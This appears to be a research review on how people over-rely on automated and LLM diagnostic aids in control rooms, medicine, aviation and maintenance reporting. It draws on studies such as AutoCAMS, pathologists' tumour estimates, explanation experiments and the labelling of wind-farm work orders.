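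Control rooms run around the clock, so tiredness is a concern. The Berlin laboratory behind the AutoCAMS experiments tested 32 engineering students once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the day session first. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, so 16 students saw it by day and 16 at night.

Seven of the 16 followed the wrong diagnosis during the day, but only one of the 16 did at night. The tired students had checked more carefully, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% by day, and had taken about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. They probably knew they were impaired and made up for it.

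The students took extra care at night, but they also reported more effort and responded more slowly to the secondary task, and those with the most automated aid had more trouble when they had to diagnose faults by hand again. One night in a laboratory is very different from a working life of night shifts, in which tiredness may no longer prompt anyone to take extra care. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people follow wrong advice mainly because they are worn out.

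In this experiment, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had opened only 61.5% of the readings needed to test it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. Some students who are misled don't check all the readings, and others check them but miss the evidence against the diagnosis. The mix seems to vary from one group of students to the next.

All these aids gave short, fixed messages to students who had learned the system days earlier. The messages named a fault without arguing for it, so the experiments don't show whether a fluent explanation would have made the students check less or more. An experienced operator may be quicker than a student to notice a reading that doesn't fit, but will also have seen far more than 18 correct diagnoses.

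### Pathologists and the 25% limit

Professional experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI program, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a time limit.

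The estimate matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that has too few, the test may miss a mutation. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI moved to the wrong side of the limit after seeing a wrong AI estimate. According to Rosbach and colleagues, studies in other medical fields have found rates between 6% and 11%.

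This figure can't be compared directly with the 43% of students who followed the wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS, because the 43% covers only a case in which the aid was wrong, while the 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the beginning. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the limit in a fifth of the assessments, and the experts had first been right in all of those, the 7% would mean that they gave up a correct answer in about a third of those cases. The 46% miss rate among security analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial is easier to compare with the students' 43%, since it also covers only a case in which the machine was wrong.

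The 7% may also be too high as a measure of the AI's influence. Such estimates vary, so some experts might have crossed the limit in a second round without AI, but there was no such round for comparison.

Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's number shifted the experts' answers towards it even when they did not adopt it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In their statistical model, the final estimate depended almost as much on the AI's number as on the expert's first estimate. In an invented example, a sample contains 18% tumour cells, and an expert first estimates 20%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 30%. The estimate has moved only halfway to the AI's number but has crossed to the wrong side of the limit.

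Anchoring would more likely affect an operator's estimates, such as how large a leak is or how long a worn bearing will last, than their choice between diagnoses, because there is no halfway point between a failing pump and a drifting flow meter.

Under time pressure, the experts did not switch from right to wrong answers more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Those with more professional experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident working alone. But higher confidence during the assisted round was associated with more reliance on the AI. A supervisor should therefore be careful about treating an operator's confidence in a machine-assisted diagnosis as a sign that the operator has checked it.

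### Pilots with an LLM assistant

In the studies discussed so far, the machine supplied a label or a number. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues gave pilots an LLM to consult in a flight simulator, in two scenarios modelled on real accidents. Of the 23 volunteers, 11 had a chat assistant that they could question by voice or text. It ran on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that is now old, and could search aircraft manuals, runway information and flying videos. The others had LISA, a system the researchers built to monitor the flight and issue short warnings unprompted.

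In the first scenario, the engine delivered too little power during take-off. The only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of 2,650 to 2,700, and the right response was to stay on the ground. All 11 pilots with the chat assistant took off and crashed. The assistant only answered questions, so it didn't help pilots who hadn't noticed a problem. Of the pilots with LISA, 80% avoided the accident.

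In the second scenario the aircraft was sound, but it was fully loaded on a very hot day at a high mountain airport. Pilots had to take off with the wing flaps up. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, so the correct setting goes against what many pilots have learned. Two of the 11 pilots asked the assistant about flaps. It gave them the setting for a typical training aircraft, and both crashed.

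The assistant made this error even though the aircraft's 419-page handbook was among the documents it could search. Its answer was also especially hard to doubt because it confirmed what most of the pilots already believed. An operator who suspects the pump and then reads that it is failing is in much the same position.

Both pilots who followed the assistant's advice in the second scenario crashed, but so did five of the nine who ignored it. These numbers are too small to show that the advice determined the outcome, although the wrong flap setting did reduce the aircraft's performance. The study also had no group without an assistant.

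Arnold and colleagues attribute the nine pilots' behaviour to frustration and lost trust after the first scenario. Many pilots also found the assistant too wordy. Plant operators would probably also stop consulting a tool that failed early on. A tool that hardly ever fails carries the opposite risk. Wickens gives the example of automation that fails in 0.1% of cases, so a typical user never experiences a failure and does not expect one.

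### A thousand invented faults

Whether an aid is worth having despite such errors depends on how many it makes and which faults they concern. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A plant has 1,000 faults over several years. Its operators would diagnose 800 of them correctly on their own. The aid diagnoses 950 correctly and 50 wrongly. The operators accept 98% of its correct diagnoses and 90% of its wrong ones:

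- Of the 950 correct diagnoses, they accept 931 and reject 19.
- Of the 50 wrong diagnoses, they accept 45 and reject 5.

If operators who reject a wrong diagnosis always find the right cause, and those who reject a correct one always settle on a wrong cause, then operators correctly diagnose 931 + 5 = 936 faults, 136 more than without the aid. They misdiagnose the remaining 64, 45 of them by accepting the aid's mistake.

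By this count, the operators' checks do more harm than good, because they correct 5 errors and introduce 19. The plant would diagnose 950 faults correctly if operators always followed the aid. That would be a good argument for dropping the human check if all misdiagnoses were equally serious.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 faults are dangerous, and that operators working alone diagnose 80% of these correctly, the same rate as for other faults. The aid's errors could be spread evenly over all faults, or they could all fall on the dangerous ones. The second case is extreme but plausible, because dangerous faults are often rare, and a diagnostic program may have had few examples of them to learn from or no entry for them.

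| Wrong final diagnoses | Operators alone | With the aid, errors spread evenly | With the aid, errors all on dangerous faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine faults | 190 | about 61 | 19 |
| Dangerous faults | 10 | about 3 | 45 |
| Total | 200 | 64 | 64 |

If the errors are spread evenly, the aid reduces both kinds of misdiagnosis. If they all fall on dangerous faults, the total is the same, but dangerous misdiagnoses rise from 10 to 45. Let a dangerous misdiagnosis cost C times as much as a routine one. The plant is equally well off with and without the aid when

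190 + 10C = 19 + 45C, so C = 171 ÷ 35 ≈ 4.9

Above that value, which a serious accident could easily exceed, the plant is better off without the aid.

The result also depends on how often operators accept wrong diagnoses. In the example they accept 90%, far more than the 43% that Manzey and colleagues measured in their first experiment. At 43%, about 21 dangerous misdiagnoses would get through instead of 45, and the aid would do more good than harm as long as a dangerous misdiagnosis was less than about 15 times as harmful as a routine one. To make no more than the 10 dangerous misdiagnoses they would make alone, operators would have to reject four out of five of the aid's wrong diagnoses and replace each rejected one with the right diagnosis. A buyer who knows only that the aid is right 95% of the time would also need its error rate for each dangerous fault to tell which column of the table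 applies.

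## Does a written explanation make people check less?

The aids that misled engineering students in the AutoCAMS simulator named a fault without explaining why, whereas an LLM also gives an explanation. Researchers measure the effect of an explanation by giving people the same AI answer with and without one, and counting how often they accept the answer when it is wrong.

In most of these experiments, people who could read an explanation accepted more of the AI's answers, often including the wrong ones. There is also some evidence that they looked at less of the underlying material. The harm shrinks, and can disappear, when the explanation makes a mistake easy to see. Most participants were online workers, and none were industrial operators.

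### More agreement, right or wrong

Two results from before LLM assistants were common still define the disagreement. The earlier one comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), in which online workers, about 100 per condition, judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT). If the AI were much more accurate than the person, an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree would raise their accuracy and look like an aid to judgement.

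One group saw the AI's answer and a confidence figure. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and an argument of one or two sentences for the LSAT. One of the researchers wrote the LSAT arguments with the help of a test-preparation book. The researcher also had to argue for wrong answers, much as an LLM does when it explains a wrong diagnosis.

Seeing the AI's answer and confidence figure helped people on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% when it came with highlighted words. The averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

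The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less. On the LSAT, where the arguments took effort to follow, only 2% of people said they used the explanations to test the AI's answer.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted in hard mazes

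Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If following an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, as it may with an LSAT argument, the explanation should do little to reduce over-reliance. It should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

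Five experiments with 731 online workers tested this. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line drawn from the start to the exit the AI suggested. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In small mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In medium mazes, people accepted wrong exits less often with the line, but the difference could have been chance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, the line clearly reduced overreliance. Following a line through a maze that size takes much less time than solving it.

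The researchers then gave another group the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"). In medium and large mazes, these people accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who had no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one.

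The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of Bansal and colleagues' explanations gave reasons for the AI's answer, whereas the lines in the mazes exposed the AI's mistakes. A written fault diagnosis is usually closer to the first kind. In the invented pump example, the message cites a real fall in the flow reading and attributes it to the pump, but nothing in the message would reveal a mistake the way a line through a wall does. Even the written maze directions were easier to check, because a patient reader could find the mistake using only the text and the maze, while the operator needs two readings that the message leaves out.

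### When a check is worth its cost

The cost-benefit argument can be written as a rule. A check pays when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose that 5% of diagnoses are wrong, a check finds 80% of the wrong ones, and catching one saves 200 minutes of lost production. Each check then saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes 3 minutes but not if it takes 15.

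A written explanation can change every number in the rule except the loss. The table continues the invented example, with the loss fixed at 200 minutes.

| What the text does | Chance of error | Chance the check finds it | Expected saving | Cost of check | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the operator to find the relevant readings | 5% | 80% | 8 min | 15 min | No |
| Names the readings that would settle the question | 5% | 80% | 8 min | 3 min | Yes |
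| Convinces the operator that only 1% of diagnoses are wrong | 1% (believed) | 80% | 1.6 min (believed) | 3 min | It seems not to, but it does |
| Names only readings that fit the wrong cause | 5% | 10% | 1 min | 3 min | It seems to, but it does not |

The second row supports giving explanations, as the large mazes did. In the third row, the operator skips a check that is worth making because its true saving is still 8 minutes. The fourth row may be the most troublesome in practice, because the operator looks up the flow, sees that it has fallen, and becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

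The answer also depends heavily on the stakes. The 15-minute check is worth doing once the loss exceeds 375 minutes (15 ÷ 0.04), and a serious accident would justify almost any check that did not delay an urgent response. In an alarm flood, though, spending three minutes on one diagnosis takes time from other alarms, so those minutes matter more than they otherwise would.

The rule also assumes that an operator who finds a mistake can work out the right cause. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models of reliance that include people's estimates of how likely they themselves are to be right. An operator who doubts the diagnosis but has no better idea may follow it anyway.

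The rule fits some of the AutoCAMS results. Students who had seen the aid fail checked more, as they should if they now expected more errors. Other results don't fit the rule well. Most of the students who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis had opened the necessary readings, so they had made the effort to check without benefiting from it. Sleep-deprived students checked more than rested ones, although checking presumably took them more effort.

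The chance that a check finds an error therefore depends on the person as well as the display. If inattention cut the 80% in the example to 20%, the saving would fall to 2 minutes, which is less than even the 3-minute check takes. Making a check quicker gets more people to look, but some of them will still miss the error.

### Newer experiments with LLM text

Experiments with explanations written by LLMs have also produced both kinds of result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) again used LSAT questions, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who read an LLM's explanation answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 55.5% for those who read an expert's explanation. When the AI was wrong, readers of the LLM explanation reached the right answer 47.5% of the time, more often than any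 other group.

This result contradicts what Bansal and colleagues found on the same kind of question. Part of the gain came from people accepting more correct answers. The group that saw only the AI's answer scored below the AI, so it must have rejected at least 19% of the AI's correct answers, while readers of the LLM explanation rejected about 11%. But those readers also caught more of the AI's mistakes, which persuasion alone can't explain. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument, which may make a weak argument easier to spot, but a fault diagnosis seldom contains everything needed to check it. Even on LSAT questions, more than half of the AI's wrong answers led to a wrong final answer.

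*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports results closer to those of Bansal and colleagues. The explanations made people rely more on the AI without improving their average accuracy. With persuasive explanations, people also took longer to decide, and fewer of them beat the AI's accuracy than with a neutral explanation or none. A supervisor might take the longer times in a log as evidence of careful checking.

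*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested written reasoning and highlighting separately in a study of decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning significantly increased the share of wrong AI suggestions that ended in a wrong decision, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. The format also mattered in the mazes, but there the written explanations failed to help rather than doing harm.

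The effect may also depend on what the explanation argues for. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of answers a person judges correct that are wrong. If someone approves 20 answers and 5 of them are wrong, false trust is 25%. False trust was very high when the explanation argued only for the AI's answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. Bansal and colleagues had explained the two most likely answers instead of one, and found no significant difference in overall accuracy.

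### *Show me the evidence*

None of these comparisons shows what people do when they can look at the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (January 2026) reported an experiment in which 208 online workers used an AI system to check claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as went into building it. The system gave a verdict of true or false and a certainty figure. Participants could open each of two evidence documents on the same screen with a click.

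Participants had up to five minutes to assess each of eight claims, and the AI was wrong on half of them. For each claim, they chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. One group read an LLM explanation of the verdict, which quoted the documents. A second group read an LLM explanation of why the system was more or less certain, for example because two passages disagreed. A third group read only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty figure.

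The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures. It counts a choice as right if the person used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 69 | 69 | 70 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
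| Right choices overall | 68.7% | 68.3% | 69.6% |

In the experiment in the second row, which tests the question most directly, written explanations reduced checking by more than 25 percentage points. People who read the explanations still made about as many right choices as the others. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict, whether it was correct or wrong.

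There are at least two ways to read this. People may have checked more efficiently, because the explanations quoted the evidence and so people needed to open less of it to reach the same judgement. Some also reported that the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Alternatively, the reduced checking may have done some harm that the experiment was too small to detect. The first two groups differed by four points in their use of wrong verdicts, a gap that would be hard to tell from chance in groups of this size.

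The experiment also can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group had it. Participants said they had used it in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only 3 of the 208 never opened any. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so the moderate link between trust and reliance comes from the same participants. People who trusted the AI less tended to use the evidence more and the explanations less.

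Two features of the study make its results look better than operators in a control room could expect. Participants could easily decline the AI's verdict because they could choose more research without having to do any, whereas an operator who rejects a diagnosis still has to deal with the alarm. The evidence was also short and already selected, and Warren and colleagues warn that out-of-context quotations could be very persuasive when the documents are longer.

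Some participants took statistics in the evidence as a sign that it was reliable, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Fault diagnoses also contain many precise figures. The "18% in the past 40 minutes" in the pump message is accurate, but an operator can't tell from it whether the pump or the meter is at fault.

### Sources, contradictions and confident wording

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of comparisons. This is Sunnie Kim, not the Kim who tested LLMs on Tennessee Eastman faults. The 308 participants, all online workers, each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, helped by a fictional LLM that was wrong half the time. The LLM's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The last column is again calculated from the published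 figures.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so people accepted many wrong answers even without an explanation. The differences between the rows are more informative than the acceptance rates themselves. An explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

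People rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as explanations of right ones (5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale). An explanation also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from 65.3% with no explanation or sources to 27.6%.

Sources helped, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the LLM was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on each question, time that an operator in an alarm flood cannot easily spare. Warren and colleagues' participants opened far more of the evidence, perhaps because it was on the same screen.

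Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Some people therefore took the contradictions as a warning, but most missed or disregarded them. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

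The experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because the instructions limited all the explanations to 180 words. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favour longer and more detailed explanations. In their earlier interviews, one participant said that more explanation would make it easier to rely on the answer. Operators could therefore trust an LLM's full-page diagnosis of a pump more than a shorter one, even if it contains no more evidence.

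Confident wording seems to have a similar effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that the problem is not limited to English. Admitting uncertainty can help. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance, and *PaperTrail* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that simple, permanent disclaimers can also help. In the work it reviews, marking individual uncertain words also reduced overreliance, but often took people more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. People may have become more doubtful about everything, including correct answers.

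In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who read long explanations of uncertainty accepted wrong verdicts least often, but the difference was not significant, and some people found the explanations contradictory and confusing. The certainty figure seemed to matter more, as people used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. The high- and low-certainty verdicts were on different claims, though, which may explain part of the gap.

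### Do professionals behave differently?

One objection is that online workers have little reason to check. They earn more by finishing quickly, and nobody suffers if they misjudge a maze, whereas an operator could lose a reactor by making a mistake.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found some evidence that automation bias is weaker when experts work on their own kind of task. It compared studies that reported automation bias with studies that did not. Of the studies that reported bias, five used online workers with no stake in the task, and two used experts on tasks outside their work. Three others tested experts on their own kind of task and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own kind of task.

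The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a small number of studies. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found automation bias, but their breakdown adds up to ten. Counting studies also gives a small experiment that failed to find an effect the same weight as a large one that found it. The studies differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Most of those that found automation bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than a diagnosis of something that has already happened.

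In the mazes, the larger bonus made people more careful, which also supports the objection. But stakes are only part of the explanation. Bansal and colleagues paid for every correct answer, told people after each review whether they had been right, and offered bonuses on the reviews that nobody could earn just by copying the AI. On two of the three tasks, their participants still followed the AI's mistakes more often when it gave explanations.

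*AI Knows Best?* compared tutors with online workers. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors made a wrong decision 66.0% of the time and online workers 75.5%. With written reasoning, the rates were 75.0% and 79.7%, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. With both reasoning and highlighting, the tutors again did significantly better (71.8% against 83.9%). These rates include mistakes that people would have made without any AI, so they overstate its influence. Still, professional knowledge gave the tutors an advantage, although the text also influenced them.

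The security analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial were professionals doing familiar work, but they missed far more attacks when the agent had wrongly cleared an email. They saw the verdict and the explanation together, so the effect of the explanation can't be separated from that of the verdict. Attitudes may matter as much as occupation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people's attitudes towards AI are a better predictor of whether they catch its errors than demographic characteristics are, and that people who view AI favourably rely on it too much.

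Overreliance rates among online workers are probably higher than they would be among experienced operators on their own plant, so the exact percentages should not go into a safety case. The finding that written explanations increase overreliance is harder to dismiss, but the evidence that they do so among professionals is limited.

Operators might pay less attention to the text than anyone in these experiments did. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts rely less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data. An operator who goes straight to the trend graphs would neither gain nor lose much from a paragraph about the pump. But during an alarm flood, when opening five graphs takes too long, the same operator might read only the paragraph.

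Existing methods would be enough to test this on operators. Researchers could give operators the same simulated faults with a fault label alone, with the label and an LLM explanation, or with the label and the readings that distinguish the likely causes. As in AutoCAMS, the simulator could record which readings operators open before they act, then pause for a question about what those readings showed. Some diagnoses would have to be wrong, and some faults would have to occur during an alarm flood. The test would also have to run for months with mostly correct diagnoses, which would be harder to arrange, because an operator who has read hundreds of accurate explanations may treat the next one differently from someone who has read eight.

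## What happens to errors in generated maintenance reports?

An error in a generated maintenance report can outlast the repair it led to, because plants keep and reuse the text. An operator usually reads an alarm explanation once, and events may soon prove it wrong, as in the invented flow-meter example, where the flow reading stayed low after the operator switched pumps. More people read a maintenance report, and they have more time, so they should catch more mistakes. But a planner uses the report to order parts and book an outage, a technician may copy it into the work order, and an engineer may rely on that work order years later.

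A report's wording can also determine who reads it. *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, describes the programmes that nuclear plants must run to find and correct problems. Reports cover everything from a cracked sidewalk to potentially unsafe conditions, and each goes to the staff who handle that kind of problem. A report that wrongly describes a fault as routine wear may never reach the specialist who would have questioned it.

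Researchers have measured how often LLMs mislabel maintenance records. The evidence on how people edit LLM drafts comes from a related profession, security analysis.

### One bearing, replaced twice

The invented report on pump P-201 recommended replacing a worn bearing in week 19. Suppose the bearing was worn because the pump and motor shafts were misaligned. The misalignment would overload any new bearing too. Everything in the table is invented.

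| Week | What staff do | Entry in the records | Actual condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | The planner orders a bearing | "Pattern matches early bearing wear. Replace the bearing." | Misalignment is wearing out the bearing |
| 19 | A technician fits the new bearing, and vibration falls | "Bearing worn, replaced. Cause: normal wear. Fixed." | New bearing, same misalignment |
| 41 | Vibration rises, and an engineer requests a new report | "Same pattern as in week 19, when a new bearing solved the problem. Replace the bearing." | The second bearing is wearing out |
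| 43 | A technician fits a third bearing | "Bearing worn, replaced. Cause: normal wear. Fixed." | New bearing, same misalignment |
| 50 | An engineer plans next year's budget | "P-201: allow for two bearings a year." | Same misalignment |

The technician acted reasonably in week 19. The bearing was worn, and the vibration fell after the repair. Only the claim of "normal wear" was false, and nobody had tested it.

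By week 41 that guess is being used as evidence. An engineer who looks up the pump's history, or a system that retrieves past work orders for an LLM, finds a repair that worked. The second report is partly based on the first, although it seems to confirm it independently. By week 50 the plant is budgeting for the fault as a normal running cost.

### How old records outvote a correct diagnosis

The scoring method in one prototype shows how this can happen in software. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, describes a system for a rice-processing plant that extracts causes from work orders and ranks them for staff and AI assistants. Each past failure adds a weight to its recorded cause:

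- 1 if a person has verified the entry
- the software's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1, if nobody has reviewed it
- 0 if a person has rejected it

A technician's verified statement about the machine adds 2 to a cause's weight. A cause's score is its share of the total weight, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as high confidence. The system adds a warning if fewer than three failures support the answer.

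Suppose P-201 has a third bearing failure, and staff have verified "normal wear" each time. The warning disappears, and normal wear scores 3/3, or 100%. A technician then measures the shafts and reports the misalignment. Misalignment now scores 2/5, or 40%, and normal wear still ranks first with 60%. Someone has to reject at least two of the old entries before the correct cause ranks first.

A person who verifies an entry may confirm only that the software read the work order correctly, without knowing whether the technician identified the right cause.

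Raj tested the system on 400 synthetic work orders, asking it 28 questions about the most likely cause of a repeated failure. It answered 23 correctly. In three of the five errors, it blamed normal wear when the true cause was poor lubrication or moisture. In two of these, the most common recorded cause was "life over", meaning worn out. Raj wrote the program that generated the records, so the test shows that wrongly recorded causes can mislead such a system, but not how often they would in a real plant.

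### Facts that could expose the mistake

The first chance to find the true cause is to examine the removed bearing before it is scrapped, because an uneven wear track can point to misalignment. Measuring the shaft alignment before restarting the pump would check for this directly. If vibration was 2.1 mm/s when the pump was healthy but only falls to 2.8 mm/s with a new bearing, something else is probably wrong.

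The second failure is stronger evidence, because a bearing that wears out in 22 weeks is probably not wearing normally, but someone still has to connect the two repairs. In a month of real records from the rice plant, Raj found three separate orders for one elevator, and nothing linked them as a recurring problem.

Raj's system looks for such repeats, but by default it flags them only after three failures of the same kind within 60 days, so it would not flag P-201. It also prompts technicians about repeated failures when fewer than half have a verified or confidently recorded cause. Both P-201 orders list "normal wear" as the cause, which the system counts as confidently recorded. It would therefore prompt technicians when a cause is missing, but not when the recorded cause is wrong.

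### Error rates on wind-farm work orders

*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on real maintenance records. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to label 16,316 work orders from 31 wind farms, covering about nine years. One of them then compared the labels on 800 orders with the original text.

| Label | Approved |
|---|---|
| Affected system | 94.8% |
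| Type of maintenance | 87.3% |
| Action taken | 85.6% |
| Failure mode | 77.5% |
| All four labels | 58.8% |

About two in five work orders therefore had at least one rejected label. The check was lenient on system and maintenance-type labels that the LLM had kept, which the researcher approved unless the text clearly contradicted them. When the LLM had changed the maintenance type to another named type, the researcher approved only 64.9% of the changes. Approval also means only that the work order supports the label, so "bearing wear" on P-201 would have passed whether or not the technician was right.

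Malyi and colleagues kept a label only if the LLM reported high confidence and did not flag it for human review. The researcher still rejected 70 of the 570 specific failure modes in the sample (12%), so the LLM's reported confidence is not enough to decide which reports a person should read.

One rejected label resembles the P-201 error. The work order recorded an alarm and an improvement after a generator bearing was replaced, which suggests a faulty bearing. The LLM labelled the fault rolling-contact fatigue, a specific kind of damage that the text did not establish. Each failure mode also comes with a general list of possible causes. For this damage at the generator's drive end, the list includes loading, vibration, contamination and age, but not misalignment. Malyi and colleagues intend the list as background, but someone who reads it beside a single work order could easily mistake it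 for a finding.

Labels can also mislead when people count them. The LLM labelled 101 orders "Replace gearbox", which to the wind-farm operator seemed too many. On review, 48 were main accounts of a reported replacement, 34 were further or possibly duplicate accounts, 9 described work that was only planned or suggested, and 10 were related work or unclear. Many of the labels were reasonable for the individual order, but a budget based on the total would have allowed for about twice as many gearboxes as the records support.

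Human labels are imperfect too. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which two expert organisations labelled the same data and produced failure rates that differed by more than 300% for some turbine parts. An LLM might at least apply one convention throughout. But one LLM labelled the 16,316 maintenance orders in under seven hours for $369, so a company can easily produce more labels than its staff can check.

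### When an LLM takes an old label literally

In Raj's test, an LLM made an existing clerical error worse. Staff sometimes mark a repair as "preventive" when something has failed, and Raj built this mistake into the synthetic records. The LLM, gpt-oss-120b, often took the word literally and classified failures as planned work. When Raj let it override hand-written rules, 99 failures disappeared from the history, and the system's accuracy on the 28 questions fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. Raj then kept the rules' answers and used the LLM's disagreements to decide which entries a person should review first. The result comes from one model with one prompt.

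*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an IBM system that uses LLMs to assign failure codes to old work orders for chillers. Its agent can then use this history to predict or recommend future work. With two older models, the agent completed 72% and 56% of 36 requests on the first attempt. Most of the failures were programming errors, which are easy to notice. A wrong failure code in the history would not stop the program, so the agent could recommend the wrong job without any visible error.

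Accuracy can be higher on narrower tasks. *A Knowledge Informed Large Language Model Framework* (2025) reports 95.1% average accuracy in classifying shutdown initiating events, which are problems, such as a loss of cooling, that begin while a nuclear plant is shut down. Classifying past events is a task that is easier to define than finding out why a bearing wore out.

Nuclear plants and grid companies are also planning or introducing tools for everyday maintenance. *O&Mgpt* (Khojandi, Coble and colleagues, 2026) proposes an LLM tool to help nuclear staff prioritise work orders. The project has a collaborator at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US utility. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes VoltWrite, a private AI system from the Dairyland Power Cooperative that field inspectors can use through augmented-reality glasses. These projects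 show what companies want from the technology, but they are not evidence that staff catch its errors.

The wind-farm, rice-plant and chiller studies tested software. None measured how many errors remain after a technician or planner edits a generated report, or how many of those errors reappear in later reports.

### Security analysts who edited LLM drafts

Security analysts write similar reports. After an incident such as a malware infection, they summarise what happened, what they did and what the damage was, and colleagues and auditors later rely on the summary. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested drafts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a now old LLM, with 18 Google analysts and 50 real incidents.

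The analysts first compared unedited LLM summaries with the ones colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human version in 61% of 211 comparisons. They noted factual errors in the LLM summary in 42% of the comparisons and in the human summary in 4%. They also noted missing details in the LLM summary in 35%. One LLM summary included the claim that a project's owner was working to improve security, which the incident record did not mention. A maintenance report could similarly include the invented sentence "shaft alignment checked after installation", and the next engineer would have less reason to check the alignment.

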